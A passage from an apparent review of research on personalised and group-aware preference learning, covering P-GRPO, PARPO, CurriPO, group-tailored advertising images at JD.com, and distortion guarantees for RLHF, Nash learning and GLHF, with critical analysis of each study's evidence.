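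The team trained Gemma-2B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. All three learned faster and reached a higher average reward with P-GRPO than with GRPO, although the paper shows this only in charts. On the test with four options, Qwen3-8B chose correctly 65.77% of the time after training with P-GRPO and 63.79% after training with GRPO. P-GRPO remained more accurate as the number of options increased.

The paper doesn't explain why a second set of results for the same model and dataset has higher accuracies throughout. The gap in the last column is the difference between the highest and lowest cluster accuracies.

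| Training | Accuracy | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 |
| GRPO, normalised by cluster within each batch | 73.7% | 11.2 |
| Variational preference learning | 75.3% | 23.2 |
| P-GRPO, 1 cluster | 73.0% | 10.1 |
| P-GRPO, 10 clusters | 75.7% | 11.3 |
| P-GRPO, 20 clusters | 75.7% | 6.9 |
| P-GRPO, 50 clusters | 74.1% | 26.9 |
| P-GRPO, 10 clusters with random labels | 72.0% | 18.4 |

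Using past rewards without any groups (the row with one cluster) gives a gain of 1.1 points over GRPO. Ten clusters add another 2.7 points, and assigning users to them at random removes nearly the whole gain. This is the best evidence that the clusters matter. With half the labels randomised, accuracy was still 74.3%, so the method seems to tolerate a fair number of wrong assignments.

Even so, the clusters seem unlikely to matter this much. If the policy is right 66% of the time for one cluster and 78% for another, which is about the gap in the table, the standard deviations of their rewards are 0.47 and 0.41. Dividing by one instead of the other changes the advantages by only about 15%. Random clusters should also perform about as well as a single cluster, since they all have roughly the same rewards, but the two results differ by a full point. This suggests that some of the differences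 in the table come from chance variation between training runs. The team's significance test (p = 0.009 for P-GRPO against GRPO) compares results on the test items, so it doesn't account for this variation. Repeating each run with several random seeds would help measure it.

The benefit to badly served users is also uncertain. With ten clusters, the gap shrinks only from 12.5 to 11.3 points, and the gap is even smaller when P-GRPO uses no groups. Twenty clusters give the most even results, and twenty also scores best on a measure of how well the clusters fit the data. With 50, some clusters probably have too little data. The paper doesn't break down accuracy by cluster size, so we can't tell from these results whether minorities gained.

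### Reviews and song descriptions

The other three experiments involve writing text, and each defines its clusters differently:

- **Music reviews:** The policy writes in the style of one of seven invented people, such as a 65-year-old urban planner who loves jazz and dislikes electronic dance music. Each persona is a cluster.
- **Book reviews from Goodreads:** The clusters are the five possible star ratings, and the prompt states the rating. A cluster therefore describes a review, and the same reader can belong to several.
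- **Song descriptions from KGRec, a music dataset:** The policy describes the song a user will play next. K-means forms ten clusters from descriptions of the songs each user has played.

In all three, the reward measures how closely the policy's text resembles a reference text. The table gives ROUGE-1, a measure of how many words the two texts share.

| Task | Model | GRPO | P-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
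| Music reviews | Qwen3-8B | 0.608 | 0.627 |
| Music reviews | Gemma-2B | 0.604 | 0.613 |
| Book reviews | Qwen3-8B | 0.608 | 0.614 |
| Book reviews | Gemma-2B | 0.553 | 0.553 |
| Song descriptions | Qwen3-8B | 0.434 | 0.465 |
| Song descriptions | Gemma-2B | 0.560 | 0.562 |

P-GRPO is never worse on this measure, but most of the gains are small. On ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words two texts share, it does slightly worse in three of the six cases. Training did little damage to general knowledge. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by at most 0.06 points for Qwen3-8B and 0.6 for Gemma-2B.

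No human judged any of the outputs. Instead, two language models compared the texts from P-GRPO and GRPO, using three versions of the instructions. P-GRPO's win rates were:

| Task | Judge: GPT-OSS-120B | Judge: Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Song descriptions | 50.1–54.6% | 52.6–56.0% |
| Book reviews | 68.3–70.0% | 67.3–75.0% |

The result is a clear win for books but close to a tie for songs. Yet ROUGE-1 improved more on songs than on books for both models, so the judges must have noticed something that word overlap doesn't measure. They saw the reference text along with the user's profile and may have favoured answers that resembled the reference, which is also what the training rewarded. A better test of personalisation would be to ask actual readers which review they would rather have written, or which song description appeals to them.

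### A reward history for each user

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Correctness to Preference*, arrived at a similar idea for AI agents, such as assistants that plan a user's day. Their method, PARPO, computes two advantages for every answer and adds them with fixed weights. The first measures general quality and is computed as in GRPO. The second measures how well the answer suits the user and is divided by the spread of that user's past rewards.

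PARPO also sets a lower limit on the baseline, based on the user's past average, so if all the answers to a prompt suit the user unusually badly, all of them can get a negative advantage. PARPO's averages give more weight to recent rewards, whereas P-GRPO weights all rewards from training equally. P-GRPO's baseline therefore lags behind as the policy improves, which probably adds noise.

On a benchmark of personal-assistant tasks, a model judge gave the full system, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a score of 0.771 out of 1. Replacing PARPO with GRPO lowered the score to 0.723. Removing only the users' histories lowered it to 0.725, so nearly all of PARPO's benefit came from the histories. This is a cleaner test of the idea than most of the Apple experiments, although it concerns individual users rather than groups.

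In this study, fifteen experts rated anonymised responses to 20 tasks and gave the full system the highest average score, with its largest lead on relevance to the user. But they compared it with a rival agent and two older commercial models, not with the same system trained by GRPO. The system also had a memory of useful skills, and removing that memory lowered its benchmark score more than removing PARPO did. The ratings therefore don't show whether people notice the effect of the normalisation.

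### CurriPO: learning the easier rewards first

Rescaling a reward doesn't help much if the policy never produces the behaviour that would earn it. Kim and Choi (2026) studied this problem in *To Go Far, Go Together*, using simulated robots that run or hop. Each scripted user preferred a certain speed, and in some tests also a certain height or energy use. Every user had their own reward model, which predicted at least 90% of held-out choices correctly.

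For some users, this accuracy made almost no difference. One user wanted the running robot to reach a speed of 5. Training a policy on that user's reward gave a satisfaction score of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score didn't improve when Kim and Choi increased the training from 0.4 million to 3.2 million steps. The robot started with no skills, and when a robot barely moves, training probably can't find the higher reward for running fast.

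Kim and Choi's method, CurriPO, uses the policies trained for easier users as starting points for harder ones:

1. Run every saved policy briefly and score its behaviour with every user's reward model.
2. Set aside users for whom no saved policy is good enough yet. Of the rest, pick the user who is currently served worst.
3. Start from the saved policy that this user's reward model scores highest, and train it on that reward, with the saved policy as the reference model for the KL penalty.
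4. Save the result and repeat.

Training can branch from any saved policy, so one branch might lead to fast running and another to low energy use. Training can also return to an earlier user if a better starting point appears. At the end, each user gets the saved policy that scores highest under their reward model.

For the user who wanted a speed of 5, satisfaction rose to 0.445. Using the same intermediate rewards in random order gave only 0.128, so the order matters. Across all the tests, CurriPO's average satisfaction was 1.2 to 2.1 times that of the best alternative. It also raised the satisfaction of the worst-served user in 15 of 16 settings. With 12 users who preferred different running speeds, the worst-served user's satisfaction was 0.348, compared with 0.089 for the best alternative.

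Sharing also saves training time. When the number of users grew from 12 to 100, CurriPO's training time rose from 1.1 to 1.6 hours, while the time to train a separate policy for each user rose from 2.6 to 22 hours.

The users in these tests had a fairly even spread of tastes, so there was usually someone in between to serve as a stepping stone. A small minority whose preferences differ greatly from everyone else's might not have one. The problem may be less severe for language models because they start out able to write in many styles, unlike a robot that can't yet walk. Kim and Choi leave tests with language models and real users for future work.

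### Projection optimization: combining policies already trained

*Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) avoids most of the training for each group. It assumes that groups care about the same objectives, such as harmlessness and humour, but give them different weights. The developer trains one policy per objective and then searches for a way to combine these policies.

Each group sets a minimum for its combined score. The formula for combining scores can favour balance between the objectives. With equal weights and the setting used in most of the experiments, scores of 1 and 0 combine to 0.25, while scores of 0.5 and 0.5 combine to 0.5. A group's target set contains every pair of scores that meets its minimum, and any pair in the overlap of all the groups' sets would satisfy everyone.

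The algorithm measures the current policy's average scores and finds the nearest point in that overlap. It uses the direction to this point to decide which objectives need more weight. It then combines the objectives' policies as Wang and colleagues do, using the new weights, and measures the scores again. The experiments used seven rounds. If a group changes its weights, the developer only has to repeat the search, but generating a reply requires running all of the policies.

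Xiong and Singh tested the method with Llama2-7B and two invented groups. They compared it with a variant of max-min training that uses the lowest of several scores for each response as the reward. Their method came closer to satisfying both groups in 7 of 10 weightings.

However, only half of those tests really involve two groups. In the five tests that combine harmlessness and helpfulness, the second group requires only that neither score be negative, which the first group's target set already requires. The results are therefore almost identical to those for one group alone. In the five tests that combine harmlessness and humour, the second group does add a requirement, and the new method wins three and loses two.

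The method can still be useful when it doesn't perform best because, unlike the max-min variant, it doesn't need retraining whenever a group changes its requirements. But everyone gets the same combined policy, which can only trade off objectives that the developer has already chosen and trained for. If a group cares about something else, such as religious sensitivity, the developer would have to train another policy first.

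## Advertising images at JD.com: group preferences among 40 million users

In February 2026, Lu and colleagues reported testing group-wise training on live shoppers at JD.com. Their system, *One Size, Many Fits*, creates a different advertising image for each group of shoppers and learns from what each group clicks on. It changes only the background behind the product, so one group might see a face cream against vibrant colours while another sees it in a minimalist setting.

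Lu and colleagues built the GAIP dataset from three weeks of advertising logs covering 40,027,535 shoppers, 2,085,969 products and 9,565,154 images. The dataset gives the click rate of each image in each of 610,172 groups.

### A separate set of groups for each product

The first component is a model that predicts clicks from the image, the product's title and 20 attributes of the shopper. These include age, gender, profession, favourite colour and whether the shopper tends to buy on impulse. Lu and colleagues added the inputs one at a time and measured how often the model scored a clicked ad above an unclicked one, which random guessing would do 50% of the time.

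| Inputs | Clicked ad scored higher |
|---|---|
| Image | 59.7% |
| + shopper's attributes | 61.0% |
| + title | 61.0% |
| + how shopper and title interact | 62.1% |
| + how shopper and image interact | 63.7% |

The last row matters most for choosing an image, because only the interaction between a shopper's attributes and the image shows which picture suits which shopper. The attributes alone show who clicks a lot, and their interaction with the title shows who wants the product. The interaction with the image adds about 1.7 percentage points, so differences in taste for images are detectable in these logs but seem small.

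For each product, the model combines a shopper's attributes with the product's title into a list of numbers, and k-means clusters the shoppers by these lists. The algorithm tries different numbers of clusters, up to five, and keeps the number with the best silhouette score. The limit of five saves computation and isn't an estimate of how many tastes exist. A silhouette score needs at least two clusters, so the method presumably splits the shoppers even when they all like the same picture.

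If each product has two to five groups, the 610,172 groups belong to roughly 122,000 to 305,000 products, or 6% to 15% of the total. Lu and colleagues removed products whose ads had been shown too rarely to give reliable click rates.

To check the groups, the researchers compared how each one ranked the same images by click rate. The rankings differed slightly more than they did with three earlier ways of modelling shoppers. But click rates are noisy, so even randomly chosen groups would produce different rankings. Including such groups in the comparison would have shown how much of the difference was due to noise.

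### One model for 610,172 groups

Each group's description consists of its centre and ten sampled members. Two of the members are fairly close to the centre, three are at a medium distance and five are near the edge, so the description reflects the group's variety as well as its average. Sampling more members made the reward model more accurate, but Lu and colleagues stopped at ten to limit storage and computation.

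A single reward model and a single generator receive this description as an input. A separate model for each group would have far too little data, because the logs contain an average of 4.6 images per product, and even five images give only ten pairs to compare, all of the same product. A shared model can learn from thousands of products what similar shoppers tend to click on, then apply this to a group with few clicks. A new product requires new group descriptions but no new model.

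Storing a separate model for each group would also be a problem. A copy of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 gigabytes, so one copy per group would take about 8.5 million gigabytes. All the group descriptions together need about 3.4 gigabytes, if each of their vectors has 128 numbers like the click model's image and title vectors. Giving each group a small set of add-on weights would also save most of the storage, but it wouldn't solve the shortage of data.

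Lu and colleagues trained the system on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 processors. The generator's initial training took about five days and Group-DPO took another 50 hours, for a total of about 1,360 processor-hours, not including time for the reward model.

Grouping shoppers also limits the number of images to generate. With at most five groups per product, the whole catalogue needs at most about 10 million images, while one image for every combination of shopper and product would require about 83 trillion. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2025) take the same approach in *HLLM-Creator*, which writes ad titles for Douyin, ByteDance's video app in China. It divides users into 256 clusters and writes titles only for the clusters most likely to be interested in each ad.

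### Training on each group's clicks

The generator is a language model that can also take images as input. It writes a description of a background, and the image model Stable Diffusion draws that background around the product. Only the language model learns from clicks.

The generator's initial training includes describing a group's typical members, predicting who else might click on an ad and writing backgrounds for particular groups. GPT-4o supplied the example answers for the background task, based on descriptions of typical members, so the generator starts from GPT-4o's guesses about what groups such as married shoppers in small cities like. Some of these guesses are probably stereotypes, which training on click data then has to correct.

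The reward model starts from the trained generator. It receives two images of the same product and a description of a user group, and predicts which image had the higher click rate in that group. Because it compares the images directly, Lu and colleagues don't have to put different groups' scores on a common scale.

In Group-DPO, the generator writes descriptions of backgrounds for a product and a group, Stable Diffusion draws them, and the reward model picks the winner of each pair. The generator then trains on these pairs using the ordinary DPO loss, with the group's description as an extra input. The loss gives no extra weight to small groups or to groups that the model fits badly.

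The main competing system is CAIG, which learns from clicks without grouping users. *CTR-Driven Advertising Image Generation with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) introduced CAIG and reports that its reward model picked the image with the higher click rate 58.6% of the time on commercial data. Lu and colleagues' reward model was 4.7% more accurate than CAIG's on a set of just over 1,200 pairs. If the 4.7% is in percentage points, the gain is unlikely to be due to chance, since each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4 points. If it is relative, the gain is closer to 3 points and the evidence is much weaker.

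Accuracies this close to 50% are not as bad as they look, because the correct answers are uncertain. Suppose two images have true click rates of 1.4% and 1.6%, and each is shown 1,000 times. The better image will get more clicks only about 64% of the time. Dividing the same views among five groups makes each group's click rates even noisier.

### A week of live traffic

The online test lasted a week and covered 10,000 products whose ads were shown often. For each product, the full system generated one image per group and showed it only to that group. The group-blind methods generated the same number of images per product but showed them to everyone.

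| System | Click rate | Change from untuned generator |
|---|---|---|
| Generator before click training | 0.0146 | – |
| CG4CTR | 0.0143 | −2.1% |
| Click training without group input | 0.0148 | +1.4% |
| CAIG | 0.0151 | +3.4% |
| Full system | 0.0154 | +5.5% |

The full system's click rate is about 4% higher than the version without group input and about 2% higher than CAIG's. The 2% lead amounts to three extra clicks for every 10,000 times an ad is shown.

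The 4% figure probably overstates the value of knowing the group. The version without group input also skipped the initial tasks about groups, so the comparison changes two things. That version was then trained with Group-DPO on preferences without group labels. If one group prefers a warm background and another prefers a cool one, this gives it conflicting training data for the same product. CAIG is the better benchmark because it was designed to work without groups, although it also differs from the full system in other ways.

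It would also be useful to compare the full system with one that generates several images without using groups, then has a group-aware model choose which one each group sees. If the simpler system worked as well, the benefit would come from matching images to shoppers, and the generator would not need a separate input for groups. Lu and colleagues could also show each group's image to a different group. If the images suit the groups they were made for, click rates should fall.

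The paper gives no margins of error for the click rates and doesn't report how many times each system's ads were shown. Because the published rates are rounded, the measured lead over CAIG could be anywhere from 1.3% to 2.7%. If every view were independent, each system would need about 1.3 million views, or 130 per product, for a 95% interval around the lead to exclude zero. Popular products could easily get 130 views in a week, but views of the same product or by the same shopper aren't independent, so the real requirement is higher.

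*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) describes noise in advertising field experiments as generally high. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write ads without dividing users into groups. In a ten-week test with 34,849 advertisers, the model raised click rates by 6.7% (p = 0.0296). The published standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 13%. The test assigned whole advertisers to one model or the other, so the figures don't carry over directly to JD.com, but a 2% lead would have been indistinguishable from chance with that much noise.

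A smaller effect can still be measured precisely. *Building a User Foundation Model for the Open Web* (2026) reports a 2.13% rise in clicks from a better ranking model, with an 80% interval of 1.55% to 3.17%. That test also lasted a week, but it used the platform's full traffic.

CAIG's own results are another reason for caution. In its original week-long test, with over 10 million views, it beat an untuned generator by 7.4%, compared with 3.4% here. The gain also varied from 3.2% for digital products to 9.5% for beauty products. The two tests used different untuned generators, but the gap between CAIG's two overall gains is larger than the full system's lead over CAIG.

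Lu and colleagues report only the overall click rate, not the rate for each group. The result therefore doesn't show whether small groups gained or whether the largest group on each product accounts for most of the improvement.

### Groups on other platforms, and one shopper at a time

An earlier test supports a gain of about this size. Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *A New Creative Generation Pipeline for Click-Through Rate with Stable Diffusion Model*, developed CG4CTR for the online retailer Shopee. Its original version chose words for the background according to features such as the shopper's age and gender. (Lu and colleagues probably ran it without groups, which may partly explain its poor result at JD.com.)

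In a test covering five product categories, CG4CTR raised clicks by 7.2% without user groups and 10.4% with them, compared with sellers' original images. Revenue rose by 6.9% and 9.7%, respectively. The version with groups therefore got about 3% more clicks and about 2.6% more revenue than the version without them. However, it had five images per group instead of five in total, and these results also lack margins of error.

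On Douyin, Chen and colleagues found that clicks rose 1.8% on ads where the automatic selection chose a personalised title. The value of conversions to advertisers rose 0.3% over the whole test. The two figures cover different sets of ads, so the smaller one doesn't show that the extra clicks were worthless. The control group already had AI-written titles, some of them adapted to the user's search.

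They also tested how much worse titles are when written for clusters of users rather than for individuals. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, titles for individual users beat titles for 256 clusters by a margin of 5.4 percentage points, while titles for eight clusters beat the advertisers' originals by 68 points. Much of the 68-point margin came from rewriting the titles to suit the search. Adding more clusters improved the titles by smaller and smaller amounts.

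A separate project at JD.com personalises ads for individual shoppers. In *Design Your Ad*, Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected the click histories of 1,145,371 shoppers, who had each clicked more than 16 ads on average. Their model generates an image and a title from a shopper's history, and they measured how closely these resembled an ad the shopper had clicked.

| Input | Background similarity | Title similarity (BLEU) |
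|---|---|---|
| No history | 0.617 | 0.225 |
| Randomly chosen past clicks | 0.606 | 0.427 |
| Full method | 0.634 | 0.435 |

Histories helped far more with titles than with backgrounds. Even the title result may have little to do with personal taste, because the model can also learn from past titles how sellers on the platform usually write. Giving the model another shopper's history would separate the two effects. Randomly chosen past clicks made the backgrounds slightly less similar, and the full method improved them only a little. This fits Lu and colleagues' click model, in which shopper-image interactions contributed little. Xu and colleagues didn't measure live clicks, so it isn't clear whether their individual images would get more clicks than the group images.

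### What a click measures

Clicks are plentiful and easy to collect because shoppers produce them without answering any questions, but a click is only indirect evidence of what someone wants. Jiang and colleagues describe the click rate as a stand-in for their real goal, the purchase rate. They used clicks because purchases are rarer and therefore give much noisier data.

The comparisons also differ from those in ordinary RLHF, where an annotator sees two responses and chooses one. A JD.com shopper sees an ad and either clicks or moves on. Each "preference" is a comparison of two images' click rates, measured over separate views, so nobody has to have seen both images.

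When only 1.5% of views lead to a click, the people most ready to click largely determine the result. Suppose impulse buyers make up a tenth of a group and click on a flashy image 6% of the time and a calm one 2% of the time. The other members click on the flashy image 1% of the time and the calm one 1.2%. The flashy image wins overall, by 1.5% to 1.28%, although nine out of ten members respond better to the calm one. Grouping by impulse buying can help, but only if the clusters separate these shoppers from the rest.

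Training on clicks can also make backgrounds suit the products less well. In *CTR-Driven Advertising Image Generation with Multimodal Large Language Models*, advertising professionals judged backgrounds generated for 1,000 products. They found 84.2% suitable before click training and 59.7% after five rounds of ordinary DPO on predicted clicks. CAIG adds a second loss that teaches the generator to prefer a background with the right product over the same background with the wrong product. With this loss, 79.8% were suitable. Professionals also checked the images before the live test.

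Group-DPO has no such second loss. Lu and colleagues don't report how often the image backgrounds suit the product, so quality could have dropped even though the click rate rose.

### Who benefits from the targeting

In most of the systems described so far, the model is meant to help the same people whose preferences shape it. Here shoppers provide the feedback, but sellers pay for the ads. A system that can identify shoppers who buy on impulse or respond strongly to promotions could learn to exploit those tendencies, because its success is measured by click rate.

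Lu and colleagues respond that they process data by group, anonymise it and label the generated images as AI-made. They also say that they don't use sensitive attributes as explicit signals. But gender, marital status and impulse buying are among the 20 attributes, and the generator is initially trained to describe groups in those terms. Anonymity keeps shoppers from being identified, but they can still be manipulated, because manipulation works just as well on a group.

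A better defence is that relevant ads can help both sides. Chen and colleagues argue that a personalised title lets users see quickly whether a product meets their needs. Their system also filters out invented claims, which they regard as clickbait even when the claims make a title more appealing. This defence works well for a title that mentions the feature a shopper cares about, but it is weaker for JD.com's images, because a prettier background adds no information about the product. The potential harm from a background is also limited, though, because the product and its picture stay the same and the shopper would probably have seen an ad anyway.

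Companies can measure benefits to users separately from benefits to sellers. *Interactor* (2026), a system that writes descriptions for search ads, raised advertising revenue by 0.74% in a live test with over 60 million views. In a separate human evaluation, the share of descriptions with the top quality grade rose by 7 percentage points. For JD.com, purchases and returns would be better evidence than ratings. If the tailored backgrounds mainly persuade people to order things they don't want, returns should rise along with clicks.

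## Overlapping groups: a guarantee for each of them

For any one product, a JD.com shopper belongs to exactly one group, but declared groups can overlap. A 50-year-old woman who works from home belongs to at least three, and she gets only one answer to each question. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, published in October 2026, Jacob Brodkey, Roberto Tamez and Aaron Roth of the University of Pennsylvania describe a method for overlapping groups called groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF). It learns one group-conditioned policy and guarantees every group a certain fraction of the welfare it could get from a mix of responses chosen just for its members.

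The guarantee uses a measure called distortion, which Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, adapted from voting theory:

distortion = welfare of the best fixed mix of responses / welfare the policy achieves

Welfare is the users' average utility, on a scale from 0 to 1. A fixed mix gives everyone the same responses with the same probabilities. The best fixed mix is the one a developer would choose if they knew every user's exact utilities, within the same KL limit as the policy. A distortion of 2 means that the policy gives users half the welfare of the best fixed mix.

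### What comparisons hide

Developers see users' choices but not their utilities, so they can't tell how much each user cares. Suppose 17% of users love reply 1 (utility 1) and get nothing from reply 2. The other 83% get nothing from reply 1 and only a little from reply 2 (utility 0.1). Average welfare is 0.17 with reply 1 and 0.083 with reply 2, so reply 1 is about twice as good.

Gölz and colleagues assume that each user follows their own Bradley-Terry model, choosing reply 1 with probability σ(β · (utility of reply 1 − utility of reply 2)). Here β measures how reliably users pick the reply they prefer, and is unrelated to the KL weight β in earlier formulas. At β = 4, the users who love reply 1 pick it in 98% of comparisons, and the others pick reply 2 in 60% of comparisons. Over all users, reply 1 wins 0.17 × 0.98 + 0.83 × 0.40, or 50%, of the comparisons, the same share as if every user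 were indifferent.

With only two replies, a policy can hedge by giving each half the time. But suppose the reply that 17% love is one of 100, and the other 99 are like reply 2. Either reply is then equally likely to win any comparison, so no algorithm can find the best reply except by luck. A random guess gives a distortion of about 2.

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

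(β/2) · (e^β + 1)/(e^β − 1)

| β | Chance of picking a reply worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 |
| 4 | 98% | 2.07 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 5.00 |

The problem gets worse as people choose more reliably. People who barely care choose almost at random, and their mistakes are the only evidence that their preference is weak. If everyone always picked the reply they liked better, a 51% majority with a trivial preference would outvote a 49% minority with a strong one.

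Several answers from the same person would help only if the method is designed to use them. Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF has the same limit no matter how many comparisons each user supplies.

### The case for one policy

A single policy can reach this limit without any information about who the users are. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) proposed a method that does this in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, as an alternative to standard RLHF. It replaces the reward model with a model that takes two responses and predicts how often people prefer the first. The goal is a policy whose responses win at least half the time against those of any other policy. At each step, the policy writes one response and an opponent writes another, and the policy's reward is its predicted chance of winning. In one version, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the original model.

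Munos and colleagues illustrate the difference with three replies and three types of user. The first type always prefers reply 2 to reply 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. For every other pair, users are equally likely to prefer either reply. If the types make up 32%, 34% and 34% of users, reply 1 wins 50.5% of its comparisons, reply 2 wins 49.5% and reply 3 wins 50%. Without a KL penalty, RLHF gives reply 1 to everyone. Nash learning gives replies 1, 2 and 3 respectively 34%, 34% and 32% of the time.

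This variety depends on majority preferences forming a cycle, so that every reply loses to another. As *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) explains, the voting rule behind Nash learning gives a reply a probability of one if a majority prefers it to each of the others. With only two replies, the one preferred by the larger group is therefore always chosen.

For average welfare, though, Nash learning has a strong guarantee. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the limit in the table, whatever the reference model and however the developer selects the pairs to compare. They also prove that RLHF's guarantee is no better than about β for large β, twice the limit, even without a KL penalty. With a KL penalty, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β.

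When people disagree, a fully flexible reward model with unlimited data ranks responses by how often each one beats a random candidate from the data, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026). This is a voting rule called the Borda count. It favours responses that are acceptable to most people over ones that some love and others hate. A response's rank also depends on which other candidates are in the data.

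For example, suppose β = 4 and 94% of users give replies 1, 2 and 3 utilities of 0.25, 0 and 1, while the other 6% give them 0, 1 and 0. Average welfare is 0.235 with reply 1 and 0.06 with reply 2, and reply 1 wins 69% of direct comparisons with reply 2. But against reply 3, reply 1 wins only 7.5% of the time and reply 2 wins 7.6%. If nearly all the comparisons involve reply 3, the reward model scores reply 2 slightly above reply 1, despite its lower average welfare.

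This would be harmless if the policy could give reply 3, the best of all. But if the reference model almost never writes reply 3, the KL limit leaves the policy with only the other two. If the limit is loose enough to let the policy shift between them, it ends up giving reply 2, which provides about a quarter of the welfare of reply 1. Nash learning would favor reply 1 because it uses the direct comparisons.

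Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, argue that this mismatch is at fault, not RLHF itself. They analyse a version of RLHF that clips the fitted rewards before training the policy. In a representative range of KL penalties, its distortion grows roughly as β · B, where B limits how far the distribution of the compared responses can be from the reference model's. If developers draw the compared responses from the reference model, distortion grows only as β, as it does for Nash learning. The paper concludes that RLHF doesn't usually break down just because users differ.

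That is a good defence of ordinary practice, since developers often collect comparisons of their own model's responses. The guarantee holds only up to an unspecified constant, so it doesn't ensure 2.07 at β = 4. It is also in tension with Zhang and colleagues' finding that independent samples from one model are too alike to reveal different values. Deliberately varied candidates reveal more about minorities, but they move the data away from the reference model.

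A single policy also spares developers from collecting users' attributes, and some uses need one answer for everyone anyway.

All of these results are about average welfare, which is their weakness. In the earlier example with groups A and B, suppose everyone gets a utility of 1 from the reply they prefer and 0 from the other. (At β = 2.2, this gives the 90% and 10% choice rates.) Without a KL limit, Nash learning always gives reply 1. Average welfare is 0.8, and no fixed mix can do better. Distortion for the whole population is therefore 1, the best possible value, even though group B's welfare is zero.

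The losses from standard RLHF are also uneven. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) compares each person's welfare under RLHF with their welfare under the policy best on average. Some people lose and others gain, depending on whether their preferences point in the same direction as the difference between the two policies. Gölz and colleagues call high average utility necessary but not sufficient, and they leave fairness as an open question.

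Perfect distortion also isn't the best possible outcome, because the benchmark gives everyone the same mix of replies. A policy that gives reply 1 to group A and reply 2 to group B has a welfare of 1 and a distortion of 0.8.

### One user, several groups

Brodkey and colleagues measure distortion separately for each group. A group's distortion is the welfare its members would get from the fixed mix that is best for them, divided by the welfare they get from the policy. This adds little difficulty when groups don't overlap, because a developer can run Nash learning once per group.

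Overlapping groups can't each receive their own best mix of replies when those mixes differ. If the best mix for women is mostly reply 1 and the best mix for people over 45 is mostly reply 2, a 50-year-old woman can't receive both. Treating every combination of memberships as a separate group would leave few or no people in most of them, because K groups can produce up to 2^K combinations, which is 1,024 for 10 groups and more than a million for 20.

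### One specialist per group

GLHF keeps one "specialist" for each group. A specialist consists of a mix of responses, which starts as the reference model's mix, and a weight, which starts equal for all groups. The algorithm then processes users one at a time:

1. Look up the user's groups and average their specialists' mixes, counting those with larger weights and learning rates more. This average is the current policy for that user.
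2. Show the user two responses, one drawn from the current policy and one picked at random from the rest, and record the choice.
3. Give the winner a positive score and the loser a negative one. The winner's score is the loser's probability under the current policy divided by the two responses' combined probability. The loser's score is minus the winner's probability divided by the same total.
4. In each of the user's groups, shift the specialist's mix towards the winner and away from the loser. If the mix breaks the KL limit, pull it back.
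5. Raise the weights of specialists that favoured the winner more than the current policy did, and lower the weights of those that favoured it less.

The specialists for all other groups stay as they were.

Suppose a user belongs to two groups, women and people over 45, whose specialists have equal weights and learning rates of 0.2. The current policy gives her replies 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%. She compares replies 1 and 2 and picks reply 1. Reply 1 scores 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and reply 2 scores −0.2/0.8 = −0.25. A win by a rarely given reply therefore changes the mixes more than a win by the usual one.

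| Specialist | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, before | 10% | 70% | 20% | 0.50 |
| Women, after | 11.8% | 67.8% | 20.4% | 0.49 |
| Over 45, before | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.50 |
| Over 45, after | 34.0% | 46.4% | 19.5% | 0.51 |

Both specialists learn from the same comparison. The specialist for people over 45 also gains influence, because it was already more inclined towards the reply she chose. (The calculation leaves out a small correction for learning rates that fall over time.)

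The algorithm saves its state before each comparison, and the final policy is the average of the policies from all the saved rounds. To answer a new user, the system can pick one of these rounds at random and use its policy. This requires no further comparisons, but the system must know which groups the user belongs to. Brodkey and colleagues point out that assistants with user accounts already have custom instructions and memory, which could supply this information.

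One kind of update raises a specialist's weight when its mix keeps beating the current policy among its members, which moves the policy towards that mix. The other kind meanwhile improves each specialist until no fixed mix beats it by much. Together, they ensure that in every group, no permitted fixed mix would win many more comparisons against the policy than it lost.

### What each group gets

With enough data, each group's distortion stays within the limit that Nash learning reaches for the whole population. Each group gets at least 76% of the welfare of its own best mix at β = 2, and at least 48% at β = 4.

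This limit comes from the shape of the logistic curve, and equals the curve's slope at zero divided by its average slope between utility differences of 0 and 1. When the utility difference is near zero, a small increase raises the chance of being chosen a lot, but when the difference is already large, the same increase adds little. A policy can therefore avoid losing comparisons by pleasing many people slightly, even if another mix would please a few people greatly.

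GLHF's guarantee measures each group against what is achievable for that group, unlike a max-min objective or weighting groups by their training loss. A group whose members disagree so much that nothing suits them all therefore doesn't limit how well the method serves the others.

The amount of data required for a given accuracy is proportional to

(number of responses − 1) · (KL limit + logarithm of the number of groups + smaller terms) / group's share of the population

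A group with half the share needs twice as many comparisons in total. The number of groups matters much less. With the paper's constants and the settings of its coffee study, going from six groups to 600 about doubles the number of comparisons needed, if the smallest share stays the same. Choosing the pairs at random requires more comparisons, because the first factor becomes the number of possible pairs. This factor is 6 instead of 3 for four responses, and 4,950 instead of 99 for 100 responses.

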